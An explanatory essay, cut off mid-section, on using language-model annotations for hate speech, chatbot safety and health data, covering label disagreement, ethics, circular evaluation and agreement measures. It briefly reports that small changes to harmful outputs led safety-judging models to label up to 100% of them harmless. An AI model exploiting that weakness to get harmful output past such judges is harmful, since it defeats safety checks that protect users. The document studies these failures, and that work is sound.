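# LLM-generated annotations in sensitive domains: when to use them, how to label them and how to limit their influence

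## What synthetic annotations are and what makes a domain sensitive

Data annotation means attaching labels or ratings to data, such as marking a social media comment "offensive" or rating a doctor's manner with a patient 4 out of 5. People have long done this work, often as crowdworkers who each judge a small share of a dataset. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do it too. A model returns a label within seconds when given a comment and instructions. A synthetic annotation is a label that a model produces in place of a person, though the item it describes may be real.

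For many tasks, replacing human annotations with LLM-generated ones raises only questions of accuracy and price. Harder questions arise when people disagree about the right label for good reasons, or when mistakes mostly affect particular groups, as can happen with hate speech, chatbot safety, health and social bias. These questions include when a synthetic annotation may replace a human judgement, how users of the data can recognise it, and how much weight it should carry.

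### Where labels end up

Usually several annotators judge the same item, and the dataset's makers combine their answers into one aggregated label, by majority vote for yes-or-no questions and by averaging for scales. Many labels become training data. Chatbot developers, for example, collect people's preferences between possible replies and train the model towards the preferred ones. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, point out that the major public preference datasets have either one annotator per example or a single consensus label.

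Other labels are the answer key for a test set. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026), a study of hate speech detection, warns that models trained and tested on aggregated labels may reproduce the majority's view. Researchers also count labels to produce findings, such as the share of a forum's posts that are hostile to migrants.

On social media platforms, a label can decide whether a post stays up. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI systems for content enforcement over the next few years. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) cites a June Financial Times report that the company aimed to move more than 90% of review for some content formats to AI by the end of the year. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays complaints from Meta employees that the systems miss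 nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. Counting mistakes requires a correct answer for each post, so those figures also depend on someone's annotations.

Annotators can label the same material differently depending on how the label will be used. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people judged the same material in two ways, for instance whether an outfit fits a description or whether it breaks a dress code based on that description. They were less willing to say that a rule was broken than to say that the features that break it were present. When annotators know what will happen to the person they judge, they seem to take it into account.

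### Three forms of synthetic annotation

The simplest form of synthetic annotation is the direct label, where a model receives an item and instructions and returns an answer with no stated point of view. *Large Language Models for Data Annotation and Synthesis* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which one model annotates the data and a second, often smaller, model learns from the annotations. The annotator may also return a confidence score or a written reason with the label.

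A simulated rating is produced by persona prompting, which means telling a model to answer as a person with stated traits, such as age, gender or ethnicity. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) gave four models demographic personas and asked for brief reasoning followed by a rating. This method doesn't require anyone with those traits to see the item. Models can also simulate the answers of a group. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) had models predict what percentage of a population would choose each answer to a question, with modest success.

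An imputed rating is a prediction of how a real annotator would have rated a text they did not label. In *Annotation Imputation to Individualize Predictions*, Lowmanstone, Wan and colleagues (2023) describe a dataset as a spreadsheet with a row for each text and a column for each annotator. Most cells are empty because each person labels only a few texts. Imputation predicts the empty cells from the filled ones, assuming that annotators who agreed before will tend to agree again. Lowmanstone and colleagues used techniques from recommender systems and a purpose-built neural network, so their imputed ratings are not synthetic annotations in the strict sense. A language model can also impute ratings. Xu, Derricks and colleagues used persona-prompted ratings to fill demographic gaps in their data, which combines simulation with imputation.

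Filling in missing ratings tends to make a dataset understate how much its annotators disagree. One of Lowmanstone and colleagues' methods lowered the average variance of each item's ratings in all six datasets they examined it on.

Each form of synthetic annotation is wrong under different conditions. A direct label of "offensive" is wrong if the comment is not offensive, which assumes that offensiveness is a matter of fact. A simulated rating is wrong if people with the stated traits would mostly answer differently. An imputed rating is wrong if annotator 17 would have given another number. Researchers can easily check an imputation method by hiding some of annotator 17's real answers and seeing whether the method recovers them. Lowmanstone and colleagues held back 5% of the annotations for this purpose.

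Synthetic text differs from synthetic annotations in that the model writes the comment, conversation or instruction itself. The survey by Tan and colleagues covers both, and a single dataset can contain both, but readers need to distinguish them to know which parts of a dataset are real. Xu, Derricks and colleagues worked partly with real conversations between doctors and patients, to which models added synthetic ratings. In the chatbot-safety dataset DICES, by contrast, a chatbot wrote its side of every conversation and people supplied all the ratings.

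### Four tests of a sensitive domain

A domain counts as sensitive if it meets any of four tests, and many domains meet several.

In domains with **contested judgement**, informed people who understand the instructions still label the same item differently. Hate speech is the standard example. *Rethinking Ground Truth* lists sources of ambiguity that instructions can't fully remove, including sarcasm, phrases that some groups accept and others find offensive, and memes whose meaning depends on the picture.

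A domain can be sensitive because errors fall on an identifiable group of people instead of spreading evenly. This is why fairness tests check whether a system treats groups alike. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) ran a small test of this kind on Perspective API, a widely used commercial system that scores text for toxicity. For anti-Black posts, the system's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of annotators who scored low. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), and Sap and colleagues call the analysis a pilot. Still, it suggests that a fairness test that takes its reference labels from such a system would build in the bias it is meant to detect.

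**Serious consequences.** A wrong label can lead to harm outside the dataset. In chatbot safety, labels help determine which replies reach the public. Raters for DICES judged, among other things, whether a conversation could directly facilitate serious and immediate harm to people or animals. If an annotator labels a harmful reply as safe, the chatbot may pass its test and give the same reply to a user.

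A domain can be sensitive because its data is private or distressing. Xu, Derricks and colleagues used 71 transcripts in which doctors discuss treatment and clinical trials with men who have prostate cancer. The transcripts contain no names, but the researchers still regard them as sensitive, and their agreement forbids them from sharing the data. Records of mental-health counselling would also clearly be sensitive. Sap and colleagues note that moderation work can do significant psychological harm to moderators, which is a reason to automate it. Confidentiality, however, is a reason not to send a transcript to the company that runs the model.

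### Human label variation

More careful annotators would not resolve all contested judgements. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) introduced the term "human label variation" for disagreement that reflects real differences of view, or several plausible answers, rather than mistakes such as a misread instruction or a misplaced click. This variation can account for most disagreement. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases.

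The two are hard to separate in practice, since a single odd answer could be either. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats annotation as measurement and divides the variation in labels into four sources: the difficulty of the item, the annotator's general leaning, passing noise, and the fit between a particular annotator and item. The framework includes a diagnostic for whether a task suits one shared truth or individual truths.

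Sap and colleagues found that ratings can closely follow raters' beliefs. They asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 short posts for offensiveness and racism, then measured their attitudes with questionnaires from social psychology. The higher people scored on racist beliefs, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts (a correlation of −0.57). People who believed more strongly that hate speech is harmful found these posts more racist (0.53). Race made a smaller difference. Black raters gave these posts an average offensiveness score of 3.85 out of 5, and white raters gave them 3.59. The researchers had expected white raters to take more offence than Black raters at harmless posts in African American English, but found no significant difference. The sample of posts was small, and 85% of the participants were white. In a second study with 571 posts and 173 raters, racist beliefs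 were again associated with lower ratings of anti-Black posts.

A rater's demographic group only partly predicts the rater's answers. Fleisig and colleagues reach the same view from a wider range of work. They report that race helps predict disagreement about hate speech, that gender and education do not, and that people's use of social media and their opinion of online toxicity help greatly. When ratings are simulated with a persona built from age, gender and ethnicity, the persona leaves out the attitudes that tracked the ratings most closely in the study by Sap and colleagues.

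### The DICES dataset

Most datasets cannot show any of this, because only three to five people judge each item and only their combined answer is kept. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents one designed to show it. DICES stands for Diversity In Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety, and the dataset contains conversations of up to five turns in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply.

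One of the two sets has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from 173 raters in India and the United States. The other has 350 conversations, each rated by all 123 of its raters, who live in the United States. The team recruited these 123 raters across three age bands and four ethnic groups. Raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political content and breaches of policy. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, their overall verdict counted as unsafe.

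Aroyo and colleagues published each rater's answers and demographic details because they regard safety as dependent on society and culture, so a single "true" label would conceal what they wanted to study. Other researchers can also use the individual answers to compare groups, try different rules for combining votes, or draw small samples to see how much the results from the usual three to five raters would have differed from those of the full pool.

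Safety labels depend a good deal on who assigns them. Google's own trust-and-safety experts labelled the same 350 conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. In 30% of the conversations, the experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe, while the reverse happened in only 4%. The majority label also hides a good deal of disagreement within the crowd, since a conversation rated by 104 people can be labelled "safe" when 51 of them called it unsafe.

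The pool had 104 people because the team excluded 19 others from its analysis for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Respecting every answer therefore has limits, and Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet fully separate sincere disagreement from error and bad task design.

### Ten raters and one model

In an invented example, ten people read a comment about an ethnic group and say whether it is offensive. Four of them belong to that group, and three of those four say yes. One of the other six says yes, so the vote is six to four for "not offensive".

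| Record | Content | Keeps | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | "Not offensive" | The more common answer | The four dissenters and the closeness of the vote |
| Distribution of ratings | 60% no, 40% yes | How divided the raters were | Who was on which side |
| Every answer, with the rater's group | Yes from 3 of 4 in the group and 1 of 6 outside it | The division and its pattern | Some of the raters' privacy |
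| Model label | One answer, yes or no | The model's output for this comment and these instructions | Any count of human views |

The majority label also depends on which annotators are hired. If only three of these ten people had been picked at random, their majority label would have been "offensive" one time in three. The majority label also leaves out information that later decisions may need. For example, a platform might want to hide comments that at least half of the targeted group finds offensive. That rule would hide this comment, but applying it requires the full record of who gave each label and whether they belong to the targeted group. Neither the majority label nor the distribution of labels is enough.

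Fleisig and colleagues object to the common practice of treating the four dissenters as inaccurate because they are furthest from the consensus. They argue that it confuses two meanings of bias: statistical distance from the average, and prejudice. A rater can be far from the average because she knows more about what the comment implies, in which case the average may reflect prejudice.

Suppose a model labels the comment "not offensive". In the data file, its label looks the same as the majority label unless a provenance record shows where it came from. But only the majority label is based on ten people's judgements that someone could go back to. A test against the majority label would mark the model correct, although it contradicts three of the four people whom the comment is about, and would mark it wrong if it agreed with those three.

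Asking the model ten times does not recover the split, because differences between its answers come from randomness in how it generates text. Asking it to estimate the split is more promising, and Hu and colleagues did this with the chatbot-style models they tested. An estimate of 40% would match the ten raters exactly, but it would still be a forecast of people's ratings, and only ratings from people can show whether it is accurate.

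## Ethical arguments for and against replacing human raters

Even if a model can accurately predict people's ratings, it is a separate question whether it should replace the raters. Researchers who propose replacing people with models mostly give practical reasons. In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) reviewed 16 such proposals, 13 of them papers and three commercial products. Fourteen mentioned speed and scale, eight cost, eight the chance to add demographic diversity, and six the protection of participants from harm. Ten favoured replacement with few or no reservations, and only one was mainly critical. Four concerned AI development, where people mostly label data and judge outputs, and the rest came from fields such as psychology, survey research and marketing.

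### A say in what counts as harm

The premises of the argument from participation are that people whom a comment or a chatbot's reply can hurt should help decide what counts as hurtful, and that rating examples gives them some influence over that decision. If both are true, replacing them with a model takes away part of their say, even when the model's ratings match theirs.

Agnew and colleagues separate representation, which means making people's interests present and responding when those interests change, from inclusion, which means sharing power. Human participants can withhold data, opt out, express discontent and resist. They can also report an unethical project to a regulator or a journalist, which a persona-prompted model won't do. A rater who thinks the instructions are too lenient about a slur can object to them. If a model replaces the rater, that power passes to whoever writes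 the prompt.

The premise about influence is weak, because most annotators have very little. Wang (2023), in *A hunt for the Snark*, summarises a survey of 44 machine learning practitioners and interviews with 16. Most respondents recognised that annotator diversity affects dataset quality, but few considered it when recruiting. Many hired through outside platforms, knew little about who did the work and treated annotators as interchangeable. Under tight deadlines, practitioners resolved inconsistent labels themselves. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) relays a warning about "participation-washing", in which cheap or free annotation labour is treated as inclusion even though communities get no real influence over a system's design.

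Replacing human raters can take away their say in how content is labelled. Crowdworkers who apply someone else's definition for a few cents per item have little say to lose, so this objection has more force where annotators have real influence or ought to have it. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) describes what such influence would require: a right to refuse projects that conflict with a community's values, without lower ratings or less work afterwards, and a share in writing the guidelines. Where those terms are missing, the objection also applies to much existing human annotation, and hiring more crowdworkers on the old terms would not answer it.

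*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) argues that models can sometimes estimate a group's views better than human annotators can, but accepts that in many high-stakes settings legitimacy requires affected communities to take part directly.

### Simulated diversity and missing consent

Whitney and Norman (2024), in *Real Risks of Fake Data*, use the term "diversity-washing" for synthetic data that only superficially answers criticism of an unrepresentative dataset. Their examples come from face recognition. Microsoft's FaceSynthetics dataset contains 100,000 artificial faces derived from scans of 511 people, only 30 of whom were Black men. The dataset includes many faces of Black men, but all of them are variations on those 30. When Whitney and Norman asked a commercial face generator to randomise race, it returned mostly white faces, though equal numbers of men and women.

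The same reasoning extends to ratings, although Whitney and Norman do not discuss them. A diverse panel is valuable because its members know and notice different things, whereas a panel of personas gets all its answers from one model. Advertising a dataset as having 200 raters from four ethnic groups, when a model played all 200, therefore misrepresents its diversity. One reply is that the model learned from text by members of all four groups, so it may have absorbed their views. Experiments are needed to test whether prompting brings those views out, and Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Replace Human Participants*, urge caution wherever participants' identities matter to the task.

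Researchers who study synthetic text often give little attention to diversity. In *Disciplinary Practices in the Generation of Text Synthetic Data*, Alvarado Garcia, Shukla and colleagues analysed 52 papers that describe how to generate such text. Twenty-five used the word "diverse" or "diversity", and eight of those addressed problems that affect non-dominant groups. Only one started from the needs of particular users, online shoppers with limited English who misspelled their searches.

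Clearly labelling a panel as simulated removes the deception but does not address consent. The consent argument holds that people are entitled to decide whether researchers use their views, and that a simulated panel bypasses this protection by giving its supposed members no such choice. Whitney and Norman point out that synthetic data makes it harder for the US Federal Trade Commission to trace a model back to people who did not consent. The Commission must do this to make companies delete models trained on deceptively collected data, as it has done with the photo company Everalbum and others.

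The argument from consent is open to doubt for generic personas. A prompt to answer as "a Black woman aged 60" doesn't refer to a particular person, and researchers routinely publish estimates about groups without asking every member. Imputed ratings are harder to defend. If annotator 17 agreed to rate 50 texts and the dataset lists 500 ratings under that number, it attributes 450 opinions to someone who never gave them. Simulating people who are missing from the data altogether can be harder still to defend. Rossi, Harrison and Shklovski (2024), in *The Problems of LLM-generated Data in Social Science Research*, observe that data may be scarce because people are unwilling to take part, or because researchers never considered them valid participants. Simulating these groups overrides their refusal or hides the fact that nobody asked them.

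### Circular evidence

Model labels can also be poor evidence about other models. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, makes this case for search engines. He works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs a long-standing series of search evaluations in which people mark the documents relevant to each query. Their marks form the answer key, and systems are scored on how well they agree with it. If a model writes the key, no system can score higher than that model, and a better system loses points wherever it is right and the model is wrong.

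Suppose people would call 40 of 100 comments offensive, and the labelling model finds 30 of them but misses ten that use a coded slur. If the model's labels are the answer key, a new classifier that agrees with people on all 100 comments scores 90%, while a copy of the labelling model scores 100%.

In an extreme case from 2001, Soboroff replaced human judgements with a random selection of the documents that competing systems had retrieved, which he treated as relevant. This made the best systems look like the worst. Other researchers later explained that random selection favoured documents many systems had found, so the test rewarded systems for resembling the others. Language models judge relevance much better than random selection does, but *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) found that some search systems still fell by up to 50 places in the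 ranking when model labels replaced human ones.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that models give inflated scores to text from their own family, a tendency researchers call self-enhancement bias. The bias can grow when the model that generated the training data is closely related to the model that judges the result. This is typical in safety training, where developers often use an earlier version of the same model as the judge.

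Soboroff concedes that human answer keys also impose a ceiling. He regards "superhuman" scores on such tests as measurement error, since a system that outperformed the human annotators would have to disagree with their answers. The ceiling alone therefore gives no reason to prefer human raters, but the system's purpose does. A classifier for offensive comments is meant to track what people find offensive, so disagreeing with their considered judgement counts against it in a way that disagreeing with another model's output does not.

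Bringing in human information that the tested systems lack can also remedy circularity. Soboroff accepts model labels in an answer key if, for instance, the labelling model has trained on human judgements about the same queries. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) describes a similar approach at Microsoft's search engine Bing. Bing's engineers chose the labelling prompt whose results best agreed with feedback from real searchers, and they regularly compare the model's labels with those of trained human assessors. Soboroff is less concerned about using model labels as rough training data than about using them in a rigorous test.

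### Annotators' work and bargaining power

Chehbouni and colleagues object to replacing human raters because of the effect on the people who now do the labelling. Annotation is the main source of income for many of them, and if models take that work, the savings go to whoever would have paid the annotators. *LLM Harms* (2025) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 annotators and prompt raters worldwide, with median pay of $2.10 an hour. It also cites a 17% fall in the price of annotation tasks between 2022 and 2024. Chatbots spread over the same period, but this does not establish that they caused the fall.

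Annotators can lose bargaining power even where they keep their jobs, because a right to refuse degrading work gives them little protection if the client can quickly switch to a model. Practitioners interviewed for *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025) said that synthetic data was often used to avoid engaging with data workers at all. Their systems still needed human input for training and testing, and the study raises the question of whether annotators will become "custodians of data quality". That could mean skilled and better-paid checking work, or just fewer hours.

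These harms are real, but they come with automation in general and don't affect whether a label is correct. They also don't justify having people continue to read abuse for $2.10 an hour. Chehbouni and colleagues themselves call for better working conditions and for alternatives designed around workers' needs. The labour argument supports duties towards annotators more strongly than it supports a ban on synthetic labels.

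### Distressing material and private records

The case for replacing human raters is strongest where the material harms the people who label it, because a model can do the work instead and, other things being equal, should. *LLM Harms* reports that clinical psychologists have documented symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress disorder among people who label graphic or hateful text to train models to refuse it. Chehbouni and colleagues, who are critical of model judges overall, note that content moderators regularly see material such as child sexual abuse, and they count relief from such work among the benefits models could bring. Neither work gives the share of workers affected, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Agnew and colleagues add that models' technical failings weaken the other arguments for replacement but not this one, because a researcher might accept worse labels to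 protect people.

Using a model could greatly reduce raters' exposure to harmful material. If three people read each of 100,000 posts, that makes 300,000 readings. If a model labels all the posts and three people check 2,000 of them, that makes 6,000. But if the model mislabels harmful posts as harmless and a platform relies on those labels, its users can be exposed to the material instead. Chehbouni and colleagues cite experiments in which small changes to harmful outputs led safety-judging models to label up to 100% of them as harmless.

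The argument also depends on the material. People rarely disagree about whether a video shows child abuse, so little is lost when a model sorts such videos. With hate speech, the people most hurt by reading it are often those whose judgement matters most. Replacing Jewish raters with a model spares them from reading thousands of antisemitic posts, but it also silences them. Agnew and colleagues suggest asking the people concerned whether they want to give up the role.

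Privacy is another reason to use models. Patients and clients have an interest in keeping strangers away from their records, and a model could label the records without crowdworkers seeing them. Whitney and Norman note that health care and finance have been particularly drawn to synthetic data because their real data is so sensitive. Those fields mostly use artificial records in place of private ones, though. Synthetic annotation protects privacy less, because the model has to process the real record. Only a model that runs on the hospital's own computers keeps every outsider away. Consent matters too, since a patient who agreed to one use of a transcript has not agreed to every other use.

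### Cost, and the panel one would really have hired

Small projects often cannot afford human labels, and without any labels they may not happen at all. One of the proposals that Agnew and colleagues reviewed put the cost of model labels at about a thirtieth of what crowdworkers charge. They accept that low prices would especially help researchers outside the large companies. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) lists shortages of experts, time and money among the reasons researchers turn to models.

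Human labels can also cost more than their advertised price. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people and models decide whether "they" refers to one person or several, had to discard the work of 23 of its 41 crowdworkers. The price per 100 examples rose from $40.98 to $93.33 once the researchers counted only usable answers. Local students cost $68.75 per 100 examples and were more accurate than the crowdworkers who called themselves experts in English.

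Cheap synthetic labels still need checking, but the projects that can least afford human labels are also the least able to detect bad synthetic ones. The Bangla study cites earlier findings that models often rely on surface cues and do worse on subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech and sarcasm. Rossi and colleagues also question claims that human responses are scarce. They point out that scans of patients with a rare disease are scarce, whereas people willing to answer questions are mostly just expensive or complicated to reach. Low prices may also make small teams dependent on tools and terms of use that a few large companies control.

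A further argument for replacing human raters is that fairness requires comparing the model with the realistic alternative, a hurried and unrepresentative panel. Critics often compare synthetic labels with those of a diverse, attentive panel that few projects ever hire. There is good evidence that real panels fall short of this ideal. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, note that the developers who used 40 contractors to align a version of GPT-3 with human preferences described them as "clearly not representative" of the people the model would affect. Chehbouni and colleagues report that, over two decades of human evaluation of machine-written text, researchers often left their criteria vague or undefined.

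It is right to compare a model with the panel a team would actually hire, but the model should also be the one the team would actually use. For a hurried team, that is probably a cheap model with an untested prompt. The GPT-3 case also shows that models are not independent of bad panels, since those 40 contractors' preferences shaped the model. A poor panel can also be a reason to hire a better one. In the pronoun study, the carefully recruited students cost less per usable example than the crowd did.

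### If all ground truth is constructed

In machine learning, "ground truth" usually means the reference labels that developers treat as correct. Högberg and colleagues argue that every ground truth is a human construction, because someone has to choose the categories, the instruments, the labellers and the rule for settling disagreements. One team trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain and got 74% accuracy. With the same pixels regrouped into five types, a new model reached 92%. Which set of labels is right depends on what they are for. In a widely used dataset of mushrooms, the makers put species of unknown edibility in the "poisonous" class, and users can no longer tell which ones they were.

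If this is correct, human and synthetic labels both result from choices, so we can't treat human labels as plain fact and synthetic ones as fake. Högberg and colleagues include synthetic data among the four main ways of constructing a ground truth. Critics therefore need a reason to reject synthetic labels other than that they are artificial.

Even if labels are constructed, some constructions are better than others. A mushroom is either poisonous or not, whatever the dataset calls it. Högberg and colleagues use the term "situated reliability" to mean that labels can be reliable for one setting and purpose and unreliable for another. They also insist that it matters who takes part in the construction. Who decides matters even more for a label such as "offensive", which no physical test can settle. The constructionist view therefore supports the argument from participation.

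Some ways of constructing ground truth are also easier to inspect than others. Rossi and colleagues argue that data are always shaped by how they are produced, and that language models give researchers far less control over that process. Researchers seldom know what data a commercial model was trained on, and the company may change the model between runs. Högberg and colleagues recommend building several ground truths for the same task and comparing the results. In a sensitive domain, that could mean scoring a classifier against labels from the affected group, a general panel and a model, and publishing all three scores.

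### A perfectly accurate simulator

Better models will weaken only some of these objections. Agnew and colleagues distinguish practical obstacles, such as invented answers and poorly modelled minorities, from conflicts that no improvement in performance can remove. Those conflicts would remain even if a simulator always returned exactly the rating a given person would have given.

| Objection | With a perfect simulator |
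|---|---|
| The labels are biased against a group | Falls, because each rating matches the real one |
| A simulated panel passes for a diverse one | The numbers would be right, but a claim that diverse people took part would still be false |
| Nobody asked for consent | Stands, and grows, because the simulator could answer for someone who had refused |
| Affected people lose their say | Stands |
| The labels are circular evidence | Falls, though only ratings from people could show that the simulator was accurate |
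| Annotators lose work | Stands, and grows, because clients would need fewer people |

Similarly, a pollster who could predict every vote would still have no authority to appoint the winner, because voting both records what people want and gives them control. Rossi and colleagues likewise expect models to improve but hold that improvement will not settle questions about the legitimacy of the resulting knowledge.

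Some claims that people are irreplaceable are predictions about technology, which future experiments could overturn. For example, Carnegie Mellon University's *Can Generative AI Replace Humans in Qualitative Research Studies?* quotes a researcher who says that human participants contribute nuances a model can't supply "no matter how good the technology is", but a perfect simulator would supply them by definition. Agnew and colleagues warn that a model trained once keeps reflecting the attitudes of its training period while people change their minds, so even a perfect simulator would need fresh human ratings to stay accurate.

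The objections that hold up concern who has authority over a label, and meeting them does not require a person to read every item. Agnew and colleagues suggest that an acceptable substitution might let participants help set the agenda, monitor whether their substitutes reflect their concerns, object, and seek redress. For antisemitic abuse, a panel of Jewish users could write the definition and rate a few hundred posts themselves. They could then let a model label the rest, inspect its mistakes periodically, and keep the power to stop it.

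## Comparisons of model labels with human labels

Before leaving part of their labelling to a model, people need to know how closely its labels match their own. The usual test is to have people and the model label the same items separately, then measure how often they agree. Agreement varies widely between tasks, and a high average can hide serious errors about a particular group.

### Cohen's kappa

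Percentage agreement is the simplest measure, but it flatters a model when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose a person and a model each mark 20 of 100 comments as offensive and give the same label to 90 of the 100. If both had picked their 20 at random, they would still have agreed on about 68: four that both call offensive (0.2 × 0.2) and 64 that both call harmless (0.8 × 0.8). Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. It is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the two actually reach:

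κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If a person labeled 80 comments harmless and the rest harmful, a model that called every comment harmless would agree with the person on 80 comments but have a kappa of 0.

Kappa is still an average over all the items. In the next invented example, 50 of 1,000 comments are about a small minority.

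| Comments | Both say offensive | Only people do | Only the model does | Neither does | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 on other subjects | 180 | 20 | 20 | 730 | 0.87 |
| 50 about the minority | 5 | 20 | 5 | 20 | 0.00 |
| All 1,000 | 185 | 40 | 25 | 750 | 0.81 |

People find 25 of the comments about the minority offensive, and the model misses 20 of them. Its overall kappa is still 0.81, which would satisfy many researchers. The problem shows up only in a separate kappa for comments about the minority, and to calculate it, researchers need to know which comments those are and have enough of them.

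### Harm statements from community surveys

*GPT is Not an Annotator* (Felkner, Thompson and May, 2024) found large differences between groups in real data. The study tested whether GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, could replace human annotators, to spare them hours of reading about hatred and violence against their own communities.

The annotators were helping to build a bias benchmark, which tests whether a language model favours stereotypes. Members of a community first complete a survey describing the stereotypes they have encountered. Annotators extract each stereotype as a short phrase, such as "are greedy". A program then builds pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they name, such as "All Jews are greedy" and "All Christians are greedy". A model's bias score is the percentage of pairs in which it gives the stereotypical sentence the higher probability, so an unbiased model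 scores 50.

Felkner and colleagues used an earlier survey of LGBTQ+ people, which had produced the WinoQueer benchmark, and a new survey of 203 Jewish people, which produced WinoSemitism. People extracted statements from the answers to both surveys, and GPT-3.5 then repeated the extraction. The researchers prompted it once for each statement that a person had already found in an answer, which made its task easier than it would be in practice.

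They then read every statement GPT-3.5 had extracted. For the LGBTQ+ survey, 38% of the statements were correct and another 22% had the right meaning but faulty grammar. GPT-3.5 had invented 31%, meaning the survey answer contained no such harm, and 6% were the opposite of what the respondent had written. The results for the Jewish survey were somewhat better, with nearly 20% invented and 3% reversed, but again fewer than half of the statements were correct.

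Many of the answers GPT-3.5 made up were stock phrases such as "are promiscuous" for LGBTQ+ people and "are manipulative" for Jews. These are real stereotypes, but the respondents in those cases had not mentioned them. Some of the answers that counted as correct used the same phrases, so GPT-3.5 may have got them right by luck.

Accuracy differed between groups, with 57% of statements correct for gay respondents and 12.5% for asexual respondents. For lesbian respondents, nearly 30% of the statements were reversed. Several had reported that others catcalled or objectified them, and GPT-3.5 turned this into claims such as "Lesbians catcall others". The published percentages imply that only 17 statements concerned lesbians, five of them reversed, so the exact rate is very uncertain. Even a few such statements are harmful in a benchmark, because they present victims as perpetrators. Automatic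 checks can easily miss them, since a reversed statement shares most of its words with the correct one.

To see whether these errors mattered, the researchers scored 20 language models on both the human-made and the GPT-made benchmarks. If both measured the same thing, models that scored high on one would also score high on the other. They tested this with R², the share of the variation in one set of scores that is explained by a straight-line relationship with the other. It was 0.73 for the Jewish survey, 0.14 for the LGBTQ+ survey and 0 for the part about lesbians. The GPT-made WinoQueer would therefore have been of very little use to a developer trying to choose the least biased model.

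The study used one basic prompt and had no second human-made version to show how closely two careful teams would match. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, so its error rates don't describe current models. Much newer models have since done far better on average at a related task, rating hateful comments on fixed questions, but they still treated comments about different groups differently. Rating a comment differs from extracting a statement from a survey answer, so that result doesn't show whether newer models would still invent or reverse harms.

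### Bangla hate speech

*Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* compares labels from 17 models with human labels on 5,000 comments from X, Facebook and YouTube. Three graduate students voted on the label for each comment, choosing from five kinds of hateful speech, such as violence and propaganda, and "not hateful", which applied to half the comments. The study appeared in 2026, but all the models date from early 2025 or before.

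The models' agreement with the students ranged from almost none to fairly high. Llama 3.3 70B and the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 Distill had kappas between about 0.72 and 0.77, while GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed below 0.25. Model size was a poor predictor of agreement, since Qwen 2.5 reached about 0.7 with only 7 billion parameters.

The best models looked much worse on the F1 score, at only about 0.44. This score falls when a model misses a label or applies one wrongly. The models could probably tell hateful comments from harmless ones but often confused one kind of hate with another, which would explain the low score. The researchers tried shorter lists of labels with some of the smaller models, and removing "offensive", which overlaps with the other labels, helped most. A platform that only needs to find hateful comments might accept a model that confuses kinds of hate, but one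 that sends threats of violence to the police could not.

The researchers also changed the identity that the prompt assigned to the annotator, for instance from "female" to "not female", and measured how much the labels shifted. The mismatch was under 3% for Llama 3.3 70B but about 21% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it reached 31% when the prompt switched between a journalist and a non-journalist. The study treats every shift as bias, which is reasonable if each comment has one correct label. But women and men may judge some comments differently, and an accurate simulation of their judgments would then shift too.

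No model met the study's standard for a "human-like" annotator, which included a kappa and an F1 score of at least 0.85. This standard is demanding for hate speech, and the best kappas would be respectable in many annotation projects. GPT-3.5 Turbo's reasons for its labels scored 0.94 for similarity to the students' reasons, even though the labels themselves were not much better than chance. Such similarity scores tend to be high for most fluent text, but the result still shows that a plausible explanation for a label is poor evidence that the label is correct.

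### Separating severity from difficulty

Kappa doesn't show why a model and people disagree. The model might flag everything more readily than people do, or it might differ from them on only one question. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) separated these possibilities with a Rasch model, a statistical method common in educational testing.

They used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people answered ten questions about a share of 50,070 comments. The questions run from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for mass killing. For any two neighbouring answers, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", the Rasch model calculates the odds that a rater picks the more hateful one:

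log-odds = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − severity of the rater − threshold for the answer

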